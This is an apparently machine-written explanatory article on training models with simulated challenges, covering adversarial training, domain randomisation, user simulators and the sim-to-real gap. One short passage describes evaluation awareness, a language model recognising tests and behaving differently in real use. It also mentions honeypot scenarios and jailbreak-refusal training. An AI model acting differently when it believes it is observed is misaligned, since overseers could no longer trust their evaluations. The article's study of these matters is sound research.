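# Training AI models on simulated real-world challenges, and how they over-specialise to them

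## What training on simulated challenges is and what over-specialisation means

Training on simulated challenges is a family of methods for making machine-learning models more robust. Developers pick a difficulty that a model may face in use, such as fog in front of a camera, a slippery floor under a robot or a user who wants help with a crime. They build an artificial version of it, called a *simulated challenge*, and train the model on that. "Robust" has a fairly broad meaning here. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), an agenda for AI safety research, applies the word to systems that keep working as intended in many circumstances, including on unfamiliar inputs and inputs designed to make them fail.

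This kind of training often improves a model's performance a lot on the simulated difficulty and less on the real one. Sometimes the model also gets worse at things the simulation left out, and this loss is called *over-specialisation*.

### Why ordinary data leaves gaps

A model's *training distribution* is the mix of situations it learns from, and its *deployment distribution* is the mix it encounters in use. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers until its average error on the training distribution is low. Much of the trouble arises because this error is an average. If one example in 100,000 shows an overturned lorry, the model can misread every overturned lorry with little effect on its average error. If no example shows one, training doesn't directly shape how the model responds to overturned lorries, and its response is a by-product of what it learned from other examples.

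A model may learn a shortcut, a pattern that gives right answers on the training data for the wrong reason. If every cow in a set of training photographs stands on grass, a model can score well by detecting grass, but it will miss a cow on a beach. *Fail2Drive* (2026), a test of driving models inside the CARLA driving simulator, reports widespread shortcut learning among seven recent models. Language models also have weak areas, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites findings that chatbots are more likely to take harmful actions in languages that are scarce in their training data.

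Hostile situations are worse, because an opponent deliberately looks for the model's errors. A model that errs on one natural image in a million looks nearly perfect until someone finds images it gets wrong and submits only those. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of online advertisers, who alter the pixels of their adverts to get past ad blockers trained on earlier adverts. The blocker's developers then retrain it, and the advertisers change the pixels again.

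### Why developers simulate instead of waiting

For many difficulties, collecting enough real examples would take far too long. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), estimated that autonomous cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. Existing fleets would need tens or even hundreds of years to drive that far. The report is about proving safety, not training, but the same scarcity applies, because a fleet that needs decades to record enough serious crashes to demonstrate reliability will not soon record enough for a training set. Waymo (2026), which operates driverless taxis, says its simulator can produce events "almost impossible to capture at scale in reality", such as a tornado or a casual encounter with an elephant.

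Danger and cost matter as much in robotics. Many robots learn by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward. The early trials are more or less random movements, which can be dangerous on physical hardware, as Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) point out in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*. The method also often needs hundreds of thousands or millions of samples, which could take thousands of hours of robot time. Modern simulators run thousands of robots at once and faster than real time, according to Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, and they can repeat an experiment exactly, which is impossible in a physical laboratory. A simulator also holds the exact position of every object in the scene, so each picture comes with its correct answer. To get correct answers for real photographs, Tobin and colleagues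 had to line objects up on a grid on a tabletop.

Real attacks on language models are plentiful, but they come after release, when they can already do harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers need specific examples of a failure before they can train against it. Developers who want those examples before attackers have them must produce their own, using paid testers or programs that write attacks.

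No simulator reproduces the world exactly. Among other simplifications, Aljalbout and colleagues note that most robot simulators treat bodies as perfectly rigid, few model the battery (so a real motor may deliver less force than the simulated one), and simulated people tend to follow preset paths. A *policy*, the learned rule by which a robot or agent chooses its actions, can score very well in simulation by exploiting such errors, and its score is then a poor guide to how it will perform on real hardware.

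### Two ways to build the training

The *challenge set* is everything the training can present, such as opponents, scenarios and changes to images. A program that paints fog of varying thickness onto daytime motorway photographs has a large challenge set in one sense, because it can make endless different pictures, but the set contains no fog at night and no rain. Developers draw on a challenge set in two basic ways.

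One way to choose training challenges is to search for ones where the model fails. The developers set limits, such as how much an image may change, and an algorithm searches within them for the version on which the current model does worst. The model then trains on that version. This changes the model's weak points, so the algorithm has to search again.

The other is *domain randomisation*, in which the simulator draws properties such as friction, lighting and camera position at random from set ranges, so that the model trains in many slightly different worlds. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) describes the usual aim as a single policy that does well on average across all of them. Tobin and colleagues hope that, with enough variety, the real world will appear to the model as one more variation. Data augmentation, a similar technique in image recognition,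 crops, blurs or recolours training pictures. *Intervention Design for Effective Sim2Real Transfer* (2020) distinguishes the two by when the change happens. Randomisation can alter the simulated scene before the simulator produces an image of it, whereas augmentation can only edit the finished image.

A developer can generate random fog with a standard graphics procedure, or search for fog that makes a model fail. Kang and colleagues searched by having an algorithm tune the procedure's settings until the image classifier gave a confident wrong answer, which random fog from the same procedure seldom caused. Searching therefore finds harder cases, but only those the algorithm can reach. Random sampling covers a wider range of cases but may never produce the one combination of settings that causes a failure.

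*Adversarial training* belongs to the searching approach, and the term has two senses. In the narrow sense, it means training on inputs that an algorithm has optimised to fool the model. Kang and colleagues, for example, generated new attacks against the current model at every training step and updated it only on the attacked images. In the broad sense, it means any training on deliberately hard situations. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as constructing inputs designed to make a model fail and then training the model to handle them. *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses the term in this sense for training a driving agent on computer-generated dangerous traffic. The broad sense also covers training a chatbot to refuse *jailbreaks*, which are prompts written to get round its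 safeguards, and training a model on a *honeypot scenario*, a staged situation that gives it an opportunity and a motive to misbehave. Both senses appear below. Singapore AISI calls adversarial training a standard but flawed defence for present AI systems.

### Limited transfer and over-specialisation

This hypothetical example, with made-up figures, shows the difference between two results that are easy to confuse. A company's model for recognising road signs performs poorly in fog, so the developers add simulated fog to the training images and test the model before and after.

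| Test images | Before fog training | After fog training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 95% | 94% | −1 |
| Simulated fog | 50% | 90% | +40 |
| Real fog | 55% | 65% | +10 |
| Rain | 60% | 52% | −8 |

Accuracy rose by 40 points in simulated fog and by 10 in real fog. The *transferred share of the gain* is the real gain divided by the simulated gain, here a quarter. This is an example of *limited transfer*, in which a model improves on a simulated challenge but improves less, or not at all, on the real one. The company is disappointed but not harmed, because its model now reads more signs in real fog than before.

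The training did not simulate rain, and the model's score in rain fell by 8 points. This drop is over-specialisation, meaning that the model fitted the training scenarios so closely that it got worse outside them. It may have come to rely on some feature of a sign that stays visible in fog but not through streaks of water. Poor transfer and over-specialisation can each occur without the other. If the model's score in real fog had risen by 38 points and its score in rain had still fallen by 8, transfer would have been excellent and the over-specialisation just as large.

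The one-point fall on clear images belongs to a separate category, *ordinary performance*, which is how well the model does on inputs with no added difficulty. Developers generally keep clear images in the training mix, so a small drop there reflects a trade-off between two things the model is learning at once.

Whether the company should release the new model depends on the deployment distribution. Suppose 80% of the signs are in clear weather, 10% in fog and 10% in rain. The fog training then lowers overall accuracy from 87.5% to 86.9%. In a foggier and drier place, with 18% fog and 2% rain, it raises overall accuracy from 87.1% to 87.9%.

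A before-and-after comparison can also understate the damage. Suppose the same amount of extra training on ordinary, fog-free photographs would have raised accuracy in rain from 60% to 63%. The fog training then left accuracy 11 points lower than ordinary training would have. Over-specialisation therefore includes performing worse than the model would have without the simulated challenge, and measuring it properly requires a second model trained the same way but without that challenge.

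Rain is a useful test in the example only because the developers kept it out of training. It is a *held-out challenge*, a kind of difficulty used only for testing, and it stops being one once they add rain to the training images. In hostile situations, the equivalent test is an *adaptive opponent*, an attacker or rival that somebody trains or tunes against the finished model. A model's resistance to last year's attacks is weak evidence that it will resist an adaptive opponent.

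### Names for the problem in different fields

Several research communities have met this problem and named it, and their names do not measure the same thing.

The *sim-to-real gap* is roboticists' term for the difference between a model's performance in a simulator and its performance in the real world. Aljalbout and colleagues use "reality gap" for the mismatch between the two environments and "performance gap" for the resulting difference in a policy's results. The distinction matters because a policy can transfer well from a crude simulator if it is insensitive to the simulator's errors. In the invented example, the performance gap is calculated from the fog images, not the rain images. The model started out 5 points worse in simulated fog than in real fog and ended up 25 points better. The gap widened even though the model improved in real fog, so a wide gap is not in itself a sign of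 harm.

Security researchers worry that a model will overfit to the attack used in training. They compare how well it resists that attack with how well it resists others, all of which may be artificial. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) applies the idea to driving and calls it "overfitting to a specific attack pattern". *Robust overfitting* is a narrower term for when a model's resistance to the same attack keeps rising on the training images but falls on new ones. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns of overfitting to one scenario or simulator seed (the number that fixes a simulator's random choices), and lists map layouts, traffic patterns and simulator bugs among the things an agent can overfit to.

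The broadest term is poor out-of-distribution generalisation, which covers any drop in performance on data unlike the training data, with or without simulation. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026) applies it to driving systems that perform strongly on familiar data but degrade sharply when conditions shift. The sign-reading model's 55% in real fog, before any fog training, is an example. It isn't over-specialisation to simulated fog, which means harm caused by the added training.

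A language model may pick up cues that distinguish an artificial scenario from a real conversation, and behave differently in the two. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. When this occurs, good behaviour in a simulated dilemma may not carry over to real use, however closely the dilemma copies the real choice.

### Where the idea came from

Researchers in image recognition and robotics came to the idea for different reasons. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that changes too small for a person to notice could make an accurate image-recognition network misclassify a picture. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues were training networks on such pictures by 2014, and in 2017 Aleksander Madry's group set out the form of adversarial training that Kang and colleagues took as the standard two years later. Roboticists were trying to overcome the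 shortcomings of their simulators. They had long tuned each simulator to match the physical machine, which Tobin and colleagues describe as slow and error-prone. Some groups varied the simulator instead, randomising friction and delays for a robot pivoting a tool, or changing the scenes for an indoor drone. In 2017 Tobin and colleagues went further and trained an object detector on simulated pictures with deliberately unrealistic random textures. It worked on real photographs, although they noted that it was still overfitting to the simulated ones. More recently, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) complain in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* that researchers who build agents from language models are rediscovering the roboticists' problem without using the existing vocabulary for it. These agents are trained in settings where every software tool responds immediately and correctly,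 then used in settings where requests contain typing errors and tools time out.

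## Choosing which challenges to simulate

Developers start with a list of what can go wrong in use. Suppose an airline wants a language-model agent to change and cancel bookings. The airline's call logs will include customers who give the wrong booking reference, write in Hindi, lose their temper or demand a refund that the fare doesn't allow. The engineers know that the booking system sometimes times out, and the security staff can describe how fraudsters impersonate passengers. The list will still be incomplete, which is one reason to hold some challenges out of training.

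How often a challenge occurs is a poor guide to its importance, because one refund to a fraudster can cost more than a thousand misread typos. Developers also need to be able to produce both the challenge and the right response to it. Typos are easy to simulate because a short program can generate a million of them, and a misspelt request has the same right answer as the original. Anger is harder because it depends on what the agent has just done. Developers can't train the agent on a fraud that nobody has invented yet, but they can train it on similar ones.

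Finally, developers must decide how realistic each simulation needs to be. More realistic simulations cost more, so a fixed budget buys fewer examples. A simulation can be crude in details that don't affect the model's task, such as the unrealistic textures in Tobin and colleagues' training pictures. Developers seldom know beforehand which details those are, so they have to find out by experiment.

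### What the main options cost and cover

Most simulated challenges belong to one of five kinds. The ratings below are rough, and a good or bad implementation can change any of them.

| Kind of simulation | Example | Cost | Coverage | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed corruptions | Blur or painted fog on photographs, typing errors in text | Very low | Only effects that somebody has programmed | Roughly right in appearance, often too uniform |
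| Bounded perturbations | The most damaging change to an input within a set limit | A search for every example | Changes inside the limit that the search can find | Usually low |
| Simulator parameters | Friction, lighting, delays in a software tool | High for the simulator, low for each extra variation | Combinations of the properties that the simulator includes | Depends on the simulator |
| Scripted scenarios | A pedestrian stepping out from behind a van, a honeypot scenario | Staff time for every script | Narrow, but able to include rare and severe events | Good in outline, weaker when the model does something unexpected |
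| Users or environments played by a language model | An angry customer, a booking system | Low to set up, with a model call for every turn | Many subjects, few styles of behaviour | Fluent but often inaccurate |

The airline would probably combine several of these. A program could add the typing errors, a simulated booking system could time out at random, the security staff could script the frauds, and a language model could play the customers.

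### Whether cheap, unrealistic examples are enough

Bounded perturbations suit images because a photograph with slightly altered pixels is still a photograph. Other kinds of data have rules that such changes can break. If a record of network traffic lists the number of connections, the bytes per connection and the total bytes, the total must equal the product of the other two. An attack that alters each number separately produces a record of traffic that no computer could send.

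Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2023), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, tested whether training on such impossible examples protects a model against realistic attacks. They studied three tasks: classifying text, detecting traffic from botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and detecting Windows malware. For each task, they trained one copy of a model on unrealistic attacks, which take little computation to generate, and another on the same number of realistic ones. They then ran realistic attacks against both copies and against a third that had not been trained on either kind of attack.

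Unrealistic attacks can be much faster to generate than realistic ones. An unrealistic text attack took 0.15 seconds per example and a realistic one took 0.7 seconds. For malware, the unrealistic attack took 0.002 seconds and the realistic one took 45.3 seconds, because the realistic attack alters an actual program and runs it in an isolated machine to check that it still works. At those speeds, generating the 1,500 malware examples used for training would take about 3 seconds with the unrealistic attack and 19 hours with the realistic one.

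The table gives the percentage of realistic attacks that each model classified correctly. The text results are for a synonym-swapping attack called PWWS, which none of the models had trained on.

| Task and data | No attacks in training | Unrealistic attacks in training | Realistic attacks in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text: film reviews | 12.2 | 19.6 | 27.5 |
| Text: offensive tweets | 18.5 | 28.0 | 45.0 |
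| Text: news | 32.4 | 39.9 | 45.7 |
| Botnet: Neris | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Botnet: Rbot | 84.9 | 100 | 100 |
| Botnet: Virut | 70.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Malware | 76.3 | 76.8 | 95.2 |

In the text task, the attack that took less compute changed letters, turning "poorly" into "pKorly", while the realistic attack used for training, TextFooler, swapped in words of similar meaning. A proofreading program caught 87% of the misspelt examples and 7% of TextFooler's. Training on misspellings gave between 36% and 56% of the improvement from training on TextFooler's examples. When the researchers also used TextFooler for the final test, the share fell to between 12% and 31%, but that comparison favours the model trained on TextFooler. Quadrupling the number of misspelt examples didn't help.

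The botnet detectors did not need realistic attacks in training. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the attack that takes less compute, repeatedly nudges all the input numbers in whatever direction most increases the model's error. None of the records it produced followed the rules of network traffic, but training on them still stopped every realistic attack and reduced ordinary performance less than realistic training did. On the Virut data, a standard score for separating botnet from normal traffic (50 is chance, 100 is perfect) fell from 80.0 to 78.8 with PGD training and to 71.9 with realistic training.

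The same fast method did not help against malware. Dyrmishi and colleagues also tried a slower attack, MoEvA2, whose examples all obeyed the known rules for data taken from Windows program files but were not working programs. The detector trained on them caught 75.8% of realistic attacks, slightly fewer than the detector without this training. Obeying the rules was therefore not enough to make the examples useful for training, and the botnet results show that it was not necessary either.

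Their explanation is geometric. A model represents each input as a point, and an attack moves the point. They scored how closely the directions of the realistic and unrealistic moves matched, with 1 meaning the same direction and 0 a right angle. The score averaged about 0.9 for text and between 0.88 and 0.97 for botnets, but only 0.39 for malware. They also measured how far each attack moved its examples, relative to the distance to the nearest genuine example of the class the attacker wanted to imitate. This ratio was 42 for the realistic malware attack and about 0.02 for the unrealistic ones, so the unrealistic examples hardly approached the realistic ones.

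Direction doesn't explain everything, since text and botnets had similar scores but very different results. For the botnets, Dyrmishi and colleagues point out that both Neris attacks relied most on the same input, the bytes sent from port 443. For text, they found that the synonym attacks were spread more widely than the misspellings and reached areas the misspellings missed. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers worked them out after seeing three results. The malware comparison is further complicated because PGD needs a model with gradients, which the malware detector lacked, so the researchers ran it on a substitute neural network. In her later account of the work, *From Testing to Defenses* (2025), Dyrmishi cautions that each task involved one type of model, one training method and one way of representing the data.

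A developer can still run the same check on a small scale, using a few realistic attacks, a batch of unrealistic ones that are easier to generate, and a short training run to see whether the unrealistic ones help. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that if a small number of unrealistic examples doesn't help, a larger number won't either. That is a sensible rule for when to stop, but it is based on two tasks and a fourfold increase in examples.

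### How closely simulated users resemble people

For the airline's agent, realism depends mostly on how customers behave. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 31 language models playing customers with 451 people in the same role. They used 165 tasks from τ-bench, a test in which an agent handles airline and shop requests by talking to a customer and operating a database. The models and the people received the same written briefs and dealt with the same agent, GPT-5.2.

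The researchers scored each simulator's faithfulness from 0 to 100 on what they call the User-Sim Index, the plain average of six parts. Four parts compare behaviour: style of communication, how the customer gives out information, how they seek or express clarity, and how they react when things go wrong. Each rests on counts of observable features, such as the share of messages that contain a polite phrase. If the simulator's count is M and the human count is H, the score for that feature is

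100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H).

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people were polite in 15.3% of theirs, so GPT-4o would score about 48 for politeness. The fifth part compares the agent's success rates with simulated and human customers on tasks of similar difficulty. The sixth compares the ratings both groups gave the agent afterwards.

People scored 92.7 when the researchers compared them with one another, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Outside OpenAI's GPT series, more capable models were not reliably more faithful simulators.

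Simulated customers were easier to serve. People wrote three words or fewer in 29% of their messages, while GPT-4o did so in 1%. In one task, a customer wanted to return an air purifier. The person typed only a name and postcode when asked, later couldn't identify the order, and needed eight turns, while GPT-4o answered in complete sentences and finished in three. Across all tasks, the agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose simulators than with people, but lower with four models specially trained to imitate users, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to those models' difficulty in following the briefs.

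The human participants could have caused some of the gap. They were paid to play customers, and someone who misreads their brief can make the agent fail in a way that a customer with a real problem wouldn't. An automatic check removed conversations that looked careless, but it can't have been perfect. All the participants lived in the United States, so the results may not hold for customers elsewhere.

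Simulated feedback overrated the experience of using the agent. When GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations as the participants, it scored the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than they did on a three-step scale, and willingness to use the agent again 0.83 points higher on a five-step scale. It was slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task. Training an agent on those ratings would do little to make it less robotic.

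Telling GPT-5-mini to behave more like a person did not solve the problem. On 50 tasks, the researchers instructed it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration after errors. Its share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human 6%, and the overall index dropped from 70.9 to 64.6.

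### What the simulated user does to the trained assistant

Zhou and colleagues did not train an agent on their simulated customers, so their results don't show how much a poor imitation harms training. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They used reinforcement learning to train copies of one small assistant with 3 billion parameters, changing only the simulated user that each copy talked to. Two other language models scored the conversations.

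One simulated user was a general-purpose language model told to play a person. The researchers made another by training the same model on messages that real people had sent to chatbots, taken from a public collection called WildChat. They then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement with the assistants' help. For at least five turns, each person compared replies from two assistants side by side, chose the better one and continued from it.

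| Comparison | Win rate for the first assistant | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the role-player vs untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained with the WildChat-based user vs untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with the WildChat-based user vs trained with the role-player | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

With real people, the assistant trained with the role-player did no better than the untrained one, meaning the original assistant before this extra training. Its training had looked successful, because its average score in conversations with the role-player had risen from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. This is an extreme case of limited transfer, but it isn't clear evidence of over-specialisation, because people didn't prefer the original assistant either.

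Testing with a different simulator would have given some warning. With the WildChat-based user, the assistant trained with the role-player scored 72.9, while the assistant trained with the WildChat-based user scored 82.5. The latter also did well with the role-player, scoring 88.7. Testing with a simulator that wasn't used in training is therefore a quick early check, although the assistant trained with the role-player still beat the original assistant's 60.9 with the WildChat-based user, and people saw no such improvement.

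Suh and colleagues also tried to improve the role-player. They measured how often each trained assistant beat the original on WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult requests from real users. The assistant trained with the basic role-player won 55.4% of the time. Opening each conversation with a real person's message raised this to 59.9%, and giving the role-player personalities such as impatience raised it to 61.3%. The assistant trained with the WildChat-based user won 68.4%. Larger models made no significant difference to the role-player but did improve the WildChat-based user, whose assistant reached 75.0% with the largest version. WildBench is also drawn from WildChat, though from a part kept out of training, so it may favour the WildChat-based user, a weakness that the study with people doesn't have.

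The advantage was largest in open-ended work. On WildBench's creative writing tasks, the assistant trained with the WildChat-based user met 12.9 percentage points more of the requirements than the assistant trained with the role-player, but there was no significant difference in mathematics or coding. The human study covered only writing. The researchers trained only one assistant with each simulated user, so the intervals in the table don't include variation between training runs.

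The two studies seem to disagree about simulators trained on human messages. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, one of these, UserLM-8B, scored 62.0 for faithfulness, well below the best role-players. Suh and colleagues followed its recipe and got the most useful simulated user in their study. The most likely reason is that the tasks differ. A τ-bench customer has to follow a detailed brief with order numbers and conditions, which a small model trained on casual messages does badly, while someone who wants help with a blog post has no such brief. The airline can't assume that a simulator that improved a writing assistant will suit its booking agent. It would do better to train a simulator on its own customers' conversations and test the resulting agent with people.

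### Checking a simulation in four places

Realistic customers are only one part of the airline's simulation. Liu and colleagues, who propose applying the roboticists' methods to language-model agents, divide the possible errors in a simulation into four kinds, taken from the standard mathematical description of reinforcement learning: observation, action, transition and reward. An agent observes something and takes an action, the action changes the state of the world (the transition), and a reward measures how well things went. Suppose a passenger wants to move a flight from Tuesday to Wednesday.

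**Observation** covers everything that reaches the agent. The simulated passenger may type clear English, while a real request could arrive in Chinese or as a faulty transcript of a phone call. Liu and colleagues cite tests in which GPT-5's error rate in operating software tools rose from 13.5% for English requests to 28.5% for Chinese ones, and Qwen3-Next-80B's rose from 5.5% to 46.5%. The models often understood the request and chose the right tool, then copied Chinese words into fields where the software required English. The airline's agent could make the same mistake by entering a city's Chinese name in the booking form, and a simulation whose passengers write only in English would not reveal it.

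**Action** covers what the agent can do. A simulated booking system may offer one tool for changing flights, while the real one has three with similar names, one of them out of date. Liu and colleagues suggest adding decoys to the simulation, such as a tool with the right name and an empty description. Delays also matter, because if the real system takes 20 seconds to act on a request, the seat may be gone by then.

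**Transition** covers what happens after the agent acts. A simulated booking system may confirm every change, whereas a real one sometimes times out or returns an incomplete reply. Developers can make the first attempt fail and see whether the agent checks the booking before trying again. They can also vary these faults at random during training.

Using a language model to simulate the booking system introduces errors. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) measured such errors in seven recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model was given the current contents of a simulated system, a request to one of its tools and that tool's code, and had to predict the tool's reply and every change to the stored data. The test had 400 cases from 167 systems, and the correct answers came from running the real code.

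The models got the stored data right 99% to 100% of the time when the request changed nothing, but only 10% to 23% of the time when it changed something. Accuracy was 36% to 72% with one change and 4% or less with five. It didn't fall steadily after that, because some of the longest lists of changes were repetitive, such as blocking ten consecutive dates in a calendar.

The written replies were much better than the data. In cases with three or more changes where the data came out wrong, four of the models still gave exactly the right reply 50% to 64% of the time. In the airline example, the reply could confirm the Wednesday flight while the passenger's record still shows Tuesday or the seat count hasn't changed. The reply gives the agent no sign of the error, and a later check of the database could penalise the agent for the simulator's mistake.

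These scores probably exaggerate the practical problem. *EnvSimBench* counts a prediction as wrong if any detail differs, and some details, such as a timestamp from the computer's clock, cannot be predicted from the information given. A wrong timestamp may not matter to the agent's training. The models in the main comparison also ran without extended reasoning, and some of the groups with many changes contained only four to six cases. Even so, the airline has little reason to let a language model keep its simulated records when an ordinary database can do so exactly. τ-bench already uses a language model for the customer and a program for the records.

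**Reward** covers how the simulation measures success. A simple rule would give the agent full marks if the database shows the Wednesday flight at the end, but it would ignore how long the passenger waited, how many paid services the agent used and whether it explained the fare difference. In Zhou and colleagues' study, participants' judgements often differed from the results of τ-bench's rule, which compares the final database with an expected result. Participants judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the rule marked as failures, and judged 33% of the conversations it marked as successes to be failures or only partial successes. The participants could be wrong too, since a customer may leave satisfied without noticing an error in the booking. The airline therefore needs staff to check both the conversation and the booking record in a sample of cases before it trains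 an agent on the rule.

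## Training against an opponent that searches for failures

When an opponent searches a challenge set for the current model's failures, training becomes a contest between the two. The opponent may be a short algorithm, a second neural network or a person paid to find mistakes.

### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this contest as one formula. It comes from robust optimisation, a branch of mathematics that they trace back to Abraham Wald's work in the 1930s and 1940s:

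min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ | The model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts |
| x and y | An input, such as a photograph, and its correct label |
| δ | A change to the input |
| S | The challenge set, here all the changes that the opponent may make |
| L | The loss, a number that is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability |
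| E | The average over inputs and labels from the training distribution |

For each photograph, the opponent picks the change in S that gives the highest loss. E averages these highest losses, and training adjusts the weights to make that average as low as possible. If S allows no change, this is ordinary training.

If the average worst loss were close to zero, the model would be right on almost every photograph, whatever the opponent did within S. This would hold even for attacks nobody has tried yet, which is why Mądry and colleagues preferred this approach to defending against one known attack at a time. A low average doesn't guarantee correct answers for changes outside S, and, as in ordinary training, the average can be low even if the model makes errors on rare kinds of photograph.

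### One training step

Nobody can calculate the exact worst change for a large neural network in a reasonable time, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD), the attack that Dyrmishi and colleagues later used on network traffic. Mądry's team trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. Each photograph is a grid of colour values from 0 to 255, and the opponent could change every value by up to 8.

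A training step begins with a batch of photographs and a small random change to each. The program then calculates the gradient of the loss with respect to the photograph, which shows for every colour value whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. It moves each value by 2 in the harmful direction. If a value ends up more than 8 from where it started, the program moves it back to the edge of the permitted range, which is the "projection" in the method's name. It does all this seven times, with a new gradient each time. With α for the step size, each move is

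new x = project ( x + α × sign of the gradient of L at x ).

Suppose one value in the original photograph is 120, so it may range from 112 to 128, and the random change takes it to 123. If a higher value increases the loss, the first two moves take it to 125 and then 127. The third takes it to 129, which the projection reduces to 128. It stays there unless the direction that increases the loss reverses, which can happen because the other values are changing too.

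The model's weights stay fixed until the seventh move is complete. The program then uses the altered photographs and their original labels to calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss. When the same photograph comes up again, the search starts from a new random point and runs against the updated model.

Danskin's theorem supports this last step. Once the search has found the worst change, lowering the loss on that changed photograph also lowers the worst-case loss. The theorem's conditions do not strictly hold for neural networks, and the search is only approximate, but Mądry and colleagues saw the loss on attacked photographs fall steadily during training.

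They also checked whether the search was missing much worse changes. For a handful of images, they restarted it from 100,000 random points and found that the final losses were all close together. They concluded that other gradient-based attacks were unlikely to do much better. This was good evidence but not proof, so a photograph that survives the search may still have a damaging change that the search didn't find. Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026), in *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training*, make the same point about current methods, and add that protection against small changes to individual inputs does not guarantee protection against a shift in the data as a whole.

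### A linear example

A model with three weights is small enough to check by hand. Suppose it multiplies three features of an input by the weights (2, −1, 0.5) and adds the results. A positive total means "accept" and a negative one means "reject". For the input (0.4, 0.1, 0.2), which it should accept, the score is

2 × 0.4 − 1 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.8.

Suppose an opponent can change each feature by up to 0.2. It lowers the score most by reducing the features with positive weights and raising the one with a negative weight, which gives (0.2, 0.3, 0.0). The score falls by 0.2 × (2 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.7 to 0.1, and the answer is still "accept". No other change within the limit can lower the score further, so the model is safe for this input at that limit. With a limit of 0.25, the score falls by 0.875 to −0.075 and the answer flips. The breaking point, where the score reaches zero, is 0.8 ÷ 3.5,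 or about 0.23.

Random testing would probably miss this flip, which the search finds immediately. If each feature moves by a random amount between −0.25 and 0.25, the answer flips about once in 1,800 tries, because all three features have to move almost as far as they can in the right directions.

Going back to the limit of 0.2, where the model was safe, suppose an attacker lowers only the first feature, by 0.5. The score is now 2 × (−0.1) − 0.1 + 0.1 = −0.2, and the model rejects the input. This change is outside the set, so the earlier calculation doesn't cover it.

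Adversarial training would shrink the weights wherever doing so reduces accuracy only slightly, because the worst-case score in a linear model is the ordinary score minus the limit times the sum of the weights' absolute values. Suppose it arrives at (1.5, −0.2, 0.5). The ordinary score drops from 0.8 to 0.68, but the worst score at a limit of 0.25 rises from −0.075 to 0.13, so the model now withstands every change within that limit. Lowering the first feature by 0.5 still gives −0.07, because that change exceeds the limit and training did not search for it.

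Mądry and colleagues saw a similar cutoff in a real network trained to read handwritten digits. During training, attacks could change each pixel's brightness by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The network read at least 89% of the digits correctly against every attack they tried within that limit, but its accuracy dropped sharply when they allowed slightly larger changes.

### When to search, how far and how often

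Developers can prepare hard examples once, before training, or search for new ones throughout. Preparing them once takes less time, and sometimes it is the only practical option. With the realistic malware attack that Dyrmishi and colleagues used, generating 1,500 new examples for each of 100 passes through the data would take 79 days.

Examples prepared in advance become less useful as the model learns. Mądry and colleagues tested their hardened CIFAR-10 network on photographs that a seven-step search had altered to fool another network of the same design, trained only on ordinary photographs. The hardened network was right 86.0% of the time, almost as often as on unaltered photographs (87.3%). Running the same search against the hardened network itself cut its accuracy to 50.0%. By the end of training, the hardened network would therefore have learned little more from examples prepared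 against an ordinary network. A common compromise is to work in rounds, in which developers attack the model, retrain it on the failures they find and attack the new version.

**The size of the allowed change** matters because a small limit leaves the model vulnerable to slightly larger changes, while a large one can make the task impossible. If every colour value could move by more than half its range, the opponent could turn any photograph into the same plain grey square. Accuracy falls well before that point. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, a 2025 work on the computing time this training takes, reports results for a small network trained on CIFAR-10 with a ten-step search. The network correctly classified 46.95% of attacked photographs with a limit of 8, 22.29% with a limit of 16 and 11.48% with a limit of 32, where guessing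 would give 10%.

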